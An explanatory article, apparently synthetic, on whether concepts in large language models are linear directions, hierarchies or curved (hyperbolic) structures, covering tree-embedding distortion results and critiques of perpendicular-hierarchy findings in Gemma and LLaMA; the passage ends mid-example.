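# Hierarchical and Curved Concept Geometry in Large Language Models

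## Concepts as directions, and what a hierarchical or curved alternative would mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model passes the text's tokens through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state or activation. The list typically has several thousand entries, so one can treat it as a point, or as a vector (an arrow from the origin), in a space with that many dimensions. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's stored unembedding vector.

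Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers; the meanings arise during training. Many interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such models, assume that each concept corresponds to a straight direction in the space of hidden states. Others propose that concepts in this space form hierarchies, trees of "is a kind of" relations such as owl, bird, animal. Still others propose that the geometry is curved, most often that it resembles hyperbolic space, in which volume grows exponentially with distance from a point. Researchers often treat hierarchy and curvature as one idea, though either can hold without the other.

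### Reading and changing a hidden state

A linear probe is a small model that detects a concept from hidden states. A researcher collects hidden states from texts with and without the concept, labels them, and fits one weight per coordinate. For a hidden state h, the probe computes a weighted sum plus a constant, w · h + b, and classifies the concept as present when the result is above zero. The points where w · h + b = 0 form a flat boundary that divides the space in two.

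Linear probes are deliberately simple. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) recounts an objection that Hewitt and Liang raised in 2019: a powerful probe may learn the task by itself, and its success then reveals little about the hidden states. A linear probe has less capacity to do this, but its failures are harder to interpret. In OthelloGPT, a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer. The model did encode the board linearly, but by whose stones they were, which the experimenters had not tried at first.

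Steering means editing a model's hidden states while it runs. A steering vector is usually a difference of means. For example, a French vector v is the average hidden state of French sentences at some layer minus the average for comparable English sentences. Adding a multiple of v to a hidden state h, giving h′ = h + αv, should push the model towards French, with α setting the strength.

A concept direction found in one setting may not work in another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how well it transfers for two concepts, shape and colour. They took the difference between the mean hidden states of squares and circles, once among red objects and once among blue ones, and measured the cosine c of the angle between the two differences. A probe built from the red objects misclassifies blue ones at a rate of approximately Φ(−c‖u‖/2σ), where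 Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖u‖ is the distance between the blue means, and σ is the spread of the blue objects along the probe. At c = 0 the error rate is one half, which is chance. If shape had a single direction, c would be 1, but Yang and colleagues note that real networks seldom reach this value.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers of the same length and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. Suppose we multiply one coordinate of every hidden state by ten and adjust the rest of the model so that its output stays the same. The steering vector's entry in that coordinate must also be multiplied by ten, while the probe's weight must be divided by ten to keep its reading the same. Converting one into the other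 requires an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, and neither the probe nor the steering vector supplies one.

### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The popular wording of the linear representation hypothesis comes from Elhage and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them in that year, but its meaning varied between papers.

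Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Smith considers the weak form well supported but the strong form much more speculative, because a long list of linear features gives little information about the features nobody has found. Lee and colleagues object that no result could refute the weak form, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some". They want every claim to name its model, layer, concept and data, and to state whether the model uses the concept in producing its output or the concept is merely readable from the hidden state, because a probe can establish only that it is readable.

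The word "linear" is ambiguous too. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three senses, which Lee and colleagues adopt. In the *subspace* sense, pairs of words that differ only in the concept differ by parallel vectors, so "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man". In the *measurement* sense, a linear probe can detect the concept, such as whether the next word will be French or English. In the *intervention* sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others, so the output switches from English to French while a female subject stays female.

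At the last layer, the subspace form implies the measurement form. The model makes the probability of each next token proportional to exp(h · u), where h is the last-layer hidden state and u is the token's unembedding vector. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore h · (u(queen) − u(king)), so the difference between the two unembedding vectors is a linear probe. If all the male–female pairs have parallel differences, one direction works as a probe for all of them.

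This argument needs the softmax formula, which applies only to the final hidden state. But experimenters keep finding that probes and steering work best in the middle of the network, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues point out and nobody has explained. In one broad test on a 28-layer model, the best layer was the fifteenth.

Even at the last layer, training does not fix the angles between concepts. Park and colleagues show that one can apply any invertible linear map to the unembedding vectors and a compensating map to the hidden states without changing the model's predictions. Directions that were perpendicular may no longer be perpendicular afterward. Any claim about angles therefore depends on a choice of inner product, which must be justified.

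In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two properties that the older wording mixed up. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah regards the second as more fundamental. A concept whose values lie along a curve can still be linear in this sense, provided that every point on the curve can be scaled up and down as a ray. Each value then still has a direction for a probe to find. On this reading, most linear methods still work when a concept's values form a curve, though the curve is evidence against the view that each concept has a single line.

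Safety research relies on the hypothesis because the tools that take the least compute depend on it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and editing hidden states, treats it as the foundation of the whole approach, including steering. Researchers have reported linear representations of truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and deception, all of which a developer might want to monitor or suppress. A single monitor only requires one concept to be linear at one layer of one model. Smith observes that a more ambitious plan, to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe, requires something close to the strong form of the hypothesis.

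### Three separate questions

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) lists the main proposals about concept geometry as linear directions; polytopes (solids with flat faces) and hierarchies; and irreducibly multidimensional manifolds (here, curves or surfaces). Some of these proposals are answers to different questions, so they are not all rivals.

A concept hierarchy is present in the representation if the arrangement of the vectors mirrors the tree of concepts, so that someone with only the vectors could work out which concepts fall under which. This can happen in more than one way. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the main axes of variation separate the broad branches of a taxonomy first and the finer ones later, without requiring exactly perpendicular concept directions.

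Linear tools might fail to read a hierarchy that a nonlinear probe can recover, or they might read it but fail to change the model's output when they edit it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines whether linear tools can read the hierarchy in intermediate layers, with cases such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, where the name spans several tokens.

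Hyperbolic space represents trees more efficiently than flat space when there are few dimensions, which is why people tend to infer curvature from hierarchy. But a language model's hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so finding a tree in them doesn't prove that the model needed curvature to store it.

A small hierarchy of concepts can be represented without curvature, and linear tools can still work on it. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". In the conference talk on that paper, Choe and colleagues express hierarchy as perpendicularity, with the vector for animal perpendicular to the vector for mammal minus the vector for animal. In an invented four-dimensional example, animal is (2, 0, 0, 0), bird is (2, 1, 0, 0) and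 mammal is (2, −1, 0, 0). Owl and sparrow are (2, 1, ½, 0) and (2, 1, −½, 0), and dog and cat are (2, −1, 0, ½) and (2, −1, 0, −½). Each step down the tree is perpendicular to the vector it starts from. The two birds lie 1 apart, as do the two mammals, and every bird lies about 2.1 from every mammal, so the distances match the tree's grouping. A probe that reads only the second coordinate can distinguish birds from mammals. Subtracting 2 from that coordinate moves the owl to the mammals' side, although its third coordinate still marks it as an owl.

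The days of the week are the opposite case, a curve without a hierarchy, since no day is a kind of another day. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around a circle. On an idealised circle with Monday at angle zero and the days evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate along Monday's direction. No other single direction puts all seven days in order either, but two coordinates locate every day. Engels and colleagues therefore call the circle linear in that it lies within a small flat subspace, and non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues count it as a counterexample to the strong form, though it need not be one by Olah's definition.

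### Two kinds of curvature

"Curved" has two meanings, and the weekday circle is curved only in the first. Extrinsic curvature is bending within a surrounding space. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has it, but distances measured along the paper stay the same, and the angles of a small triangle drawn on it still add up to 180 degrees. Intrinsic curvature means that distances within the surface differ from those on any flat sheet, so it can be detected by measuring without leaving the surface. An orange peel has it, which is why the peel can't be pressed flat without tearing or stretching. A sphere has positive intrinsic curvature, and hyperbolic space has negative intrinsic curvature.

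A one-dimensional curve has no intrinsic curvature, because any piece of it, such as an arc of a circle, can be straightened like a bent wire without stretching. A circle or spiral of concepts is therefore not evidence for hyperbolic geometry, which concerns distances within a surface or higher-dimensional shape. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) makes the related point that one number, the angle, locates a point on a ring, even though a flat ring takes up two dimensions of the surrounding space and a warped one takes up more.

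The choice of inner product matters less for curvature than for angles. A linear change of coordinates can make perpendicular directions oblique, but it cannot give a flat space intrinsic curvature. The space of hidden states can be flat as a whole and still contain curved surfaces, just as ordinary three-dimensional space contains spheres.

Concept vectors give evidence of a hierarchy if they match a reference tree, such as the hand-built noun taxonomy in the lexical database WordNet, and the match disappears when the vectors are shuffled. Evidence for linear access comes from probes that succeed on unseen examples and from edits that change the model's output as intended. Showing curvature requires showing that a curved geometry fits the distances between concepts better than a flat one with the same number of dimensions.

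## How trees fit in flat space and in hyperbolic space

The distance between two nodes of a tree is the number of edges on the path between them. In the earlier example of birds and mammals, owl and sparrow are 2 apart, because the path goes up to bird and down again, and owl and dog are 4 apart. An embedding assigns each node a point in a space, and mathematicians judge it by its distortion. For every pair of nodes, they divide the distance between the two points by the tree distance. The distortion is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. A distortion of 1 means the embedding reproduces every distance up to a common scale, while a distortion of 2 means it stretches some distances twice as much as others.

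### The smallest tree that flat space distorts

A tree with a centre and three leaves cannot be embedded exactly in flat space, with all its distances preserved. Each leaf is 1 from the centre and 2 from every other leaf. Two points that are each 1 from the centre can be 2 apart only if they lie on opposite sides of it. As *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) points out, the second and third leaves would then both have to lie opposite the first, which puts them in the same place. Any tree with a branching point contains this pattern, so only simple chains can be embedded exactly.

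The best compromise puts the leaves at the corners of an equilateral triangle around the centre. Each leaf is still 1 from the centre, but the leaves are √3, or about 1.73, apart instead of 2, so the distortion is 2/√3, or about 1.15. Extra dimensions don't help, because three leaves always lie in a plane and moving the centre out of that plane only takes it further from them.

With more leaves, the number of dimensions starts to matter. In k − 1 dimensions, k leaves can sit around the centre at equal distances from one another, as four leaves do at the corners of a tetrahedron. The distortion is then √(2(k − 1)/k), which stays below √2, about 1.41, for any number of leaves.

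In a fixed number of dimensions d, distortion must grow with the number of leaves n. Suppose an embedding shrinks no distance and stretches none by more than a factor of D. The leaves then lie within D of the centre and at least 2 from one another, so balls of radius 1 around them do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius D + 1. Comparing volumes gives n ≤ (D + 1)^d. A million leaves need a distortion of at least 999 in two dimensions and at least 9 in six. In twenty dimensions the bound falls below 1 and is uninformative, because distortion is never less than 1. Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2003) showed in *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* that every tree with n nodes and edges of length 1 embeds in the plane with distortion at most proportional to √n, so no such tree is much worse than this star.

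### Why hyperbolic space has more room

Each level of a binary tree has twice as many nodes as the one before, but the circumference of a circle in the flat plane grows only in proportion to its radius r, as 2πr. In the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, the circumference is 2π sinh r, where sinh r = (e^r − e^(−r))/2. The two circumferences are close at r = 1, where they are 6.3 and 7.4, but at r = 10 they are about 63 and 69,000. The tenth level of a binary tree has 1,024 nodes. If we space them evenly around a circle of radius 10, neighbours are 0.06 apart along the flat circle and 68 apart along the hyperbolic one.

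Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, used this comparison to motivate a method of embedding taxonomies. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, later used it to motivate their search for hyperbolic structure inside BERT, an early language model.

To compute with hyperbolic space one needs coordinates for it. Nickel and Kiela used the Poincaré ball, which represents the whole infinite space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. Lengths depend on position: a tiny step at the point x has a hyperbolic length equal to its ordinary length times 2/(1 − ‖x‖²). This factor is 2 at the centre, about 10.5 at a point 0.9 of the way to the boundary, and about 100 at 0.99. Adding up these lengths along the shortest path from u to v gives the distance formula

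d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) ),

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine and grows like a logarithm. From the centre, the points at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are 2.9, 5.3 and 7.6 away, and the boundary itself is infinitely far. The shortest paths, or geodesics, are diameters of the ball and arcs of circles that meet the boundary at right angles. A taxonomy fits naturally with its root near the centre and its leaves near the boundary. A node's distance from the centre then reflects how specific the concept is, and the distance between two nodes reflects how closely related they are.

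Hyperbolic space resembles a tree in its shortest paths as well as in its volume. For two points equally far from the centre in perpendicular directions, the direct route in flat space is always 0.71 times as long as the detour through the centre. In the Poincaré ball, the ratio is 0.88 for points at radius 0.9 and 0.95 for points at radius 0.999, and it approaches 1 towards the boundary. The direct route saves about 0.69 units, no matter how far out the points are. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, compare this to a tree, where the shortest path between two siblings runs through their parent.

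Since the saving is nearly constant, enlarging the tree makes it negligible. With three leaves at distance 1 from the centre, the best drawing in the hyperbolic plane has distortion 1.12, not much better than in the flat plane. With edges of length 10, the distortion falls to 1.015. In flat space, enlarging a drawing doesn't change its distortion, because all the ratios between distances stay the same.

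### Embedding a taxonomy in a few dimensions

Nickel and Kiela tested the idea on WordNet, using 82,115 nouns and 743,241 pairs in which one noun is a kind of the other, directly or through intermediate nouns. Training moved each noun towards the broader nouns above it in the taxonomy and away from ten randomly chosen unrelated nouns. For each noun, they then ranked each of its broader nouns by distance against all the unrelated nouns and computed mean average precision, which is 100% when the broader nouns always come first. With five dimensions, the Poincaré embedding scored 82.3% and the flat embedding 2.4%. On average, a broader noun ranked about 5th in the Poincaré ball and about 3,542nd in flat space.

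De Sa and colleagues did without training. Extending a method by Sarkar, they computed the position of every node directly:

1. Put the root at the centre, with its children evenly spaced on a circle of hyperbolic radius τ.
2. For each child, reflect the whole plane so that the child lands at the centre. A hyperbolic reflection leaves all distances unchanged.
3. Space the child's own children evenly around it at distance τ, leaving one slot for its parent, and reflect everything back.
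4. Repeat down to the leaves.

If no node has more than m neighbours, choosing τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 ln(2m/π) guarantees a distortion of at most 1 + ε, for any ε > 0. On WordNet, a two-dimensional embedding achieved a mean average precision of 98.9%.

This accuracy requires very precise numbers. For a binary tree, where m = 3, a distortion of 1.1 requires edges about 14 units long. A leaf ten levels down is then about 140 units from the centre, which places it less than 10⁻⁶⁰ from the boundary in the coordinates of the Poincaré ball. Double-precision arithmetic rounds the leaf's coordinate distance from the centre to exactly 1, which puts the leaf at infinity. For WordNet in two dimensions, De Sa and colleagues needed almost 500 bits per coordinate. They could reduce this to 32 bits by using ten dimensions, so extra dimensions are useful in hyperbolic space too. The number of bits grows in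 proportion to the longest path in the tree but only with the logarithm of its branching, so the method suits short, bushy hierarchies much better than long chains.

Later constructions reduced the problem. *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (2025) reports distortions between 1.07 and 1.14 in 4 to 20 dimensions, for trees with three, five or seven branches per node and a maximum path length of eight. *Weighted Embeddings for Low-Dimensional Graph Representation* (2024) states that good hyperbolic embeddings are still hard for algorithms to find and hard to work with, and that good flat embeddings of hierarchies are possible.

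### One perpendicular direction for every edge

Flat space can represent any tree exactly if we change which quantity has to match the tree distance. Coenen and colleagues gave a simple recipe. Put the root at the origin and give every edge its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Each node's point is its parent's point plus one unit step in the direction of the edge between them. The seven-node tree of animals has six edges, so it needs six dimensions:

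| Concept | Point |
|---|---|
| animal | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| bird | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| mammal | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| owl | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| sparrow | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

Owl minus sparrow is (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0), whose squared length is 2, the tree distance. Owl minus mammal is (1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0), with squared length 3, and owl minus dog is (1, −1, 1, 0, −1, 0), with squared length 4. This works for every pair because each edge on the path between two nodes is a unit step perpendicular to the others, so the squares of the steps add up by Pythagoras's theorem. A tree with n edges therefore fits in n dimensions with squared distances equal to tree distances. Coenen and colleagues offered this to explain why structural probes, which read a sentence's grammatical tree from hidden states, use squared distance.

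Every coordinate here is 0 or 1, so the same points also work without squaring if distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. The survey *Finite metric spaces* notes that every tree embeds exactly under this measure.

Squaring distances does not change their order. If owl is closer to sparrow than to dog, it remains so, and any method that only finds nearest neighbours gives the same answer. De Sa and colleagues also found that an embedding can preserve neighbours while distorting distances. They used principal component analysis, a standard flat method, to embed an evolutionary tree of 344 nodes. With up to 200 dimensions, the flat embedding identified every node's neighbours correctly, but its distances were off by 75% on average, compared with 0.6% for the hyperbolic construction in two dimensions.

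The two geometries differ in the space between the nodes. In the hyperbolic embedding, the shortest path from owl to dog passes close to bird, animal and mammal, so its midpoint lies near animal. In the flat embedding, the shortest path is a straight line with midpoint (½, ½, ½, 0, ½, 0), which is exactly 1 away from each of owl, bird, animal, mammal and dog. The same edit can therefore have different effects on two representations that contain the same tree.

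With one dimension per edge, a tree with as many nodes as WordNet has nouns (82,115) would need 82,114 dimensions. Fewer are enough if the edges' directions are only approximately perpendicular, as random directions in a high-dimensional space are. Coenen and colleagues therefore considered a version in which every edge gets a random vector. In d dimensions, the squared distance between two nodes m edges apart then averages m, with a standard deviation of m√(2/d). With 4,000 dimensions, the typical error is 2.2%, and even the worst of the tree's roughly 3.4 billion pairs of nodes would be off by only about 15%. For a given accuracy, the number of dimensions has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

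### Ordinary distances with unlimited dimensions

A defender of hyperbolic geometry may object that squaring the distances is a trick, and that ordinary distances should match the tree. The embedding with perpendicular edges does poorly by this standard. It places nodes that are m edges apart at distance √m. The longest path in a binary tree of depth k has 2k edges, so the distortion is √(2k), or about 4.5 at depth 10.

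Flat space can do considerably better. Jean Bourgain proved in the 1980s that the lowest possible distortion for a complete binary tree of depth k, with no limit on the number of dimensions, grows in proportion to √(log k). Going from depth 10 to depth 1,000 multiplies the distortion by only about 1.7, although the deeper tree has more than 10³⁰⁰ nodes. *Trees and Markov convexity* (Lee, Naor and Peres, 2007) describes one ingredient of such embeddings. The edges along a whole downward path share a direction, instead of each edge getting a new one, so the path keeps its full length.

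The distortion still cannot stay constant as the tree grows. *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees* (Linial and Saks, 2003) gives a short proof by applying the problem of the three leaves at many scales. A fork consists of a node v, an ancestor u some distance above it, and two descendants w and w′ the same distance below it on different branches. Each fork is an enlarged copy of the centre with three leaves. If the routes from u through v to w and w′ are both nearly straight, w and w′ end up close together, although they are far apart in the tree. To keep them apart, at least one route must bend at v.

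But a path of k steps of limited length cannot bend sharply at every scale. Linial and Saks proved an inequality that limits the sum of the squared bends over spans of 2, 4, 8 steps and so on up to k. There are about log k scales, so at least one fork has bends of at most about 1/√(log k) relative to its size. The embedding squeezes the lower ends of that fork together by this factor, so the distortion must be at least proportional to √(log k).

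*Low distortion euclidean embeddings of trees* (Linial, Magen and Saks) proved that any tree with n nodes can be fitted into flat space with a distortion of at most the order of log log n. Matoušek improved this to √(log log n), which Bourgain's binary trees show to be the best possible rate. These results leave out a constant factor, so they give the rate at which distortion grows, not the distortion itself. The growth is extremely slow, with √(log log n) rising from 1.6 for 82,115 nodes to 2.3 for 10⁸⁰ nodes. By this standard, trees are among the easier networks to fit into flat space, since the worst networks need a distortion of the order of log n. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (Popescu, 2026) draws this contrast and extends the slow rate to a wider family of tree-like structures.

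De Sa and colleagues are therefore right that hyperbolic space can achieve lower distortion than flat space, even when the flat space has unlimited dimensions. Lee, Naor and Peres report that Bourgain deduced a stronger result from his theorem, that no embedding of the whole hyperbolic plane into flat space has finite distortion, even with infinitely many dimensions. But a hierarchy of concepts in a language model, unlike the hyperbolic plane, is finite and usually shallow. For a tree of that kind, the theorem implies that flat embeddings with enough dimensions have only modestly more distortion than hyperbolic ones.

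### The argument from dimension

The results that make flat space look unsuitable for trees assume a small, fixed number of dimensions. One is the volume bound for stars. Another is from *Euclidean Crowding-Driven Adaptive Euclidean-Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (2026), which proves that in a fixed number of flat dimensions, the nodes at a given level crowd together as a tree gets deeper. *Hyperbolic Sphericity* (2026) studies how many dimensions are needed to draw every node as a ball of the same size, with two balls overlapping exactly when their nodes are neighbours. Any tree can be drawn this way in the hyperbolic plane, while in flat space a star with n leaves needs a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as log n. Needing twenty dimensions instead of two is a real difference, but it hardly matters in a space with thousands.

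Nickel and Kiela's experiment seemed to contradict this, because their flat embeddings remained poor even with 200 dimensions. In *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, Bansal and Benton (2021) repeated the experiment with Nickel and Kiela's released code and got very different results for flat space. The table gives mean average precision in per cent.

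| Dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Nickel and Kiela | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Flat, Bansal and Benton | 2.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Poincaré, Nickel and Kiela | 82.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Poincaré, Bansal and Benton | 85.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |

Up to 20 dimensions, the hyperbolic advantage is as large as Nickel and Kiela reported. At 50 dimensions the two geometries score about the same, and at 100 and 200 flat space scores slightly higher. Nickel and Kiela attributed their low flat scores to a regularisation method they had since switched off. Bansal and Benton suspect that it confined the flat points to a ball of radius 1, a limit that the Poincaré ball requires but flat space does not. When they imposed this limit, the flat score in 100 dimensions fell from 92% to about 12%,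 and when they relaxed it to radius 5, the score recovered completely.

Fifty dimensions are little more than 1% of a hidden state with 4,000 entries. Bansal and Benton made a similar comparison with BERT, whose smaller version uses 768 dimensions. A language model must store much else in the same space, including other hierarchies, so dimensions might still be scarce enough for curvature to help. Showing this for a particular model would require evidence that its space is crowded, as well as evidence of a tree.

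The theorems also concern what a space can hold, and training may not find the best arrangement in either geometry. *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks* (2026) compared flat and hyperbolic classifiers in 2 to 64 dimensions, using classes that form a tree. The flat classifiers were more accurate, by 4 to 6 percentage points once accuracy had levelled off at around 16 dimensions. The hyperbolic classifiers were better at placing sibling classes near one another, and this lead grew with dimension, to 5 points at 64, because the flat classifiers got worse. Curvature can therefore affect what a network learns even when flat space has plenty of room for the tree.

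Hierarchy alone is thus weak evidence for curvature in a language model. The points in the six-dimensional embedding of the animals lie in flat space, yet their squared distances are exactly those of a tree. A test of tree-likeness such as Gromov hyperbolicity would therefore give a perfect score if applied to the squared distances.

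## Hierarchy as perpendicular directions in the output layer

Choe and colleagues started from assumptions about how concepts should respond to editing and derived an arrangement much like the one with a perpendicular direction for every edge. They looked for it in the unembedding vectors of two open models, Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. The measurements matched the theory, but critics soon found that meaningless categories can also fit it.

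### An inner product for concepts

Training does not fix the angles between unembedding vectors, so Choe and colleagues must first choose an inner product. They use the *causal inner product*, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently in the model's output, as the output's language and the sex of its subject can. An inner product is causal if it makes every causally separable pair perpendicular, so that steering along one concept does not change the other.

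They estimate this inner product by whitening the unembedding vectors. A token with unembedding vector u gets the new vector

g = C^(−1/2)(u − ū),

where ū is the average over the vocabulary and C is the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors vary in each direction. After this step they vary equally in every direction. To compensate, the hidden state h becomes C^(1/2)h. The dot product of the two new vectors is h · u − h · ū, and since h · ū is the same for every token, the next-token probabilities do not change.

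With an inner product, one vector can serve as both a probe and a steering vector. But whitening only estimates the causal inner product, using the unembedding vectors and no information about which concepts are separable. The critics object to what this estimate does to arbitrary vectors.

### Why the child's step is perpendicular to the parent

Let a be a direction of length 1 for the concept "animal". Adding a to the hidden state should make animal words more likely to come next. It should not make "dog" more likely relative to "cat", because a would then be a mixture of "animal" and "dog". Adding a changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by a · (g(dog) − g(cat)), so this quantity must be zero.

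The same argument applies to any two animal words and to any two non-animal words. All animal words therefore have the same dot product with a, and all other words share a lower one, which we can set to zero by moving the origin. Choe and colleagues call the animal words' dot product b and define the animal vector as b times a. Fixing the vector's length makes it meaningful to subtract one concept's vector from another's.

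Now consider the mammal vector minus the animal vector. Its dot product with every non-animal word is zero, and among animals it is higher for mammals than for the rest. Adding it therefore favours mammals over other animals. The animal vector must not affect that choice, and under the causal inner product, this means that the two vectors are perpendicular:

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0.

The theorem assumes that exact concept vectors exist, while Choe and colleagues expect a trained model to have only approximate ones.

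It also follows that bird minus mammal is perpendicular to both animal and animal minus plant. Successive steps down one branch are perpendicular to each other, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up, and more specific concepts have longer vectors. This arrangement resembles the construction of Coenen and colleagues, which gives each edge its own direction, except that the steps can have any length and the steps to two siblings need not be perpendicular.

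The theory also predicts the shape formed by the vectors for mutually exclusive categories such as mammal, bird and fish. If the model can produce any mixture of probabilities over the three, it must be able to make fish more likely without changing the odds of mammal against bird. If the three vectors lay on one line, any shift along it that changed the probability of fish would also change those odds, so the vectors must form a triangle. By the same argument, four categories form a tetrahedron, and k categories form a simplex, the equivalent shape in k − 1 dimensions. The simplex for the kinds of animal is perpendicular to the animal vector.

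The theory uses flat space, since it needs only a linear change of coordinates, subtraction and dot products. Choe and colleagues write that they found no connection to hyperbolic geometry in language models, but none of their experiments compared a hyperbolic fit with a flat one.

### Measuring 957 concepts from WordNet

For the test, Choe and colleagues represented each concept as a list of words. The list for "mammal" contained every word below "mammal" in WordNet, along with plurals and capitalised forms. They kept the concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

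They estimated a concept's vector by using a variant of linear discriminant analysis to find a direction along which the concept's words lie far from zero and close together. If m is the average of the words' whitened vectors and S is their covariance matrix, the direction d is S⁻¹m, scaled to length 1. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the words differ from one another. The concept vector is (d · m)d. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, far more than a typical list has words, so S required a statistical correction. The plain average m is a simpler estimate, but the words' projections onto it scatter more widely.

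As a control, Choe and colleagues repeated the analysis after shuffling the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector for "sandwich". This keeps the vectors, the whitening and the word lists the same, and removes only the link between vectors and meanings.

They first fitted each concept vector to 70% of the words and checked it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for words that don't. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most concepts, and random words averaged close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words also fell to about 0, because the average of a list of unrelated words does not predict where another word from the list will lie.

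They also calculated how adding a contrast between two parent concepts to the hidden state changes the log-odds of word pairs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this change over all word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast further down the tree | Change in that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
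| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Adding the animal vector barely changes the lower contrast, between kinds of animal, on average, but it does change individual pairs. A change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds of a particular reptile against a particular mammal by about 3.4. The changes are the same for every text because they are dot products between the added vector and the unembedding vectors. Choe and colleagues fitted the concept vectors to the same words they measured here, which makes large changes in the parent contrast easier to obtain than on new words.

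Finally, they compared the concept vectors with one another. Concepts closer together in WordNet had higher cosine similarity, and siblings such as mammal and bird had similar vectors. The cosine similarity between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to 0 across the hierarchy, as the theorem predicts, but not when they centred the vectors without whitening them. The results were similar for verbs and for LLaMA-3.

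### Nonsense categories and random vectors

Golechha and Nandi (2024), in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on categories that should not have shown the pattern. They asked ChatGPT for five lists of unrelated words, one of which began with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. These nonsense categories also produced perpendicular vectors and simplices. They also tried lists of emotion words, expecting joy words to have negative values along the sadness direction, but the joy words clustered around zero, much as if joy and sadness were unrelated.

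In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. After whitening, the same perpendicular directions and polytopes appeared. The researchers concluded that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

They explain this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. With as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular, so we can write a as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. Now invent a hierarchy. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and divide the bleggs into three kinds, with a as the only "lant", b as the only "nant" and c as the only "blip". If each concept's vector is the average of its tokens, then

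- blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0),
- lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0),
- lant − blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0).

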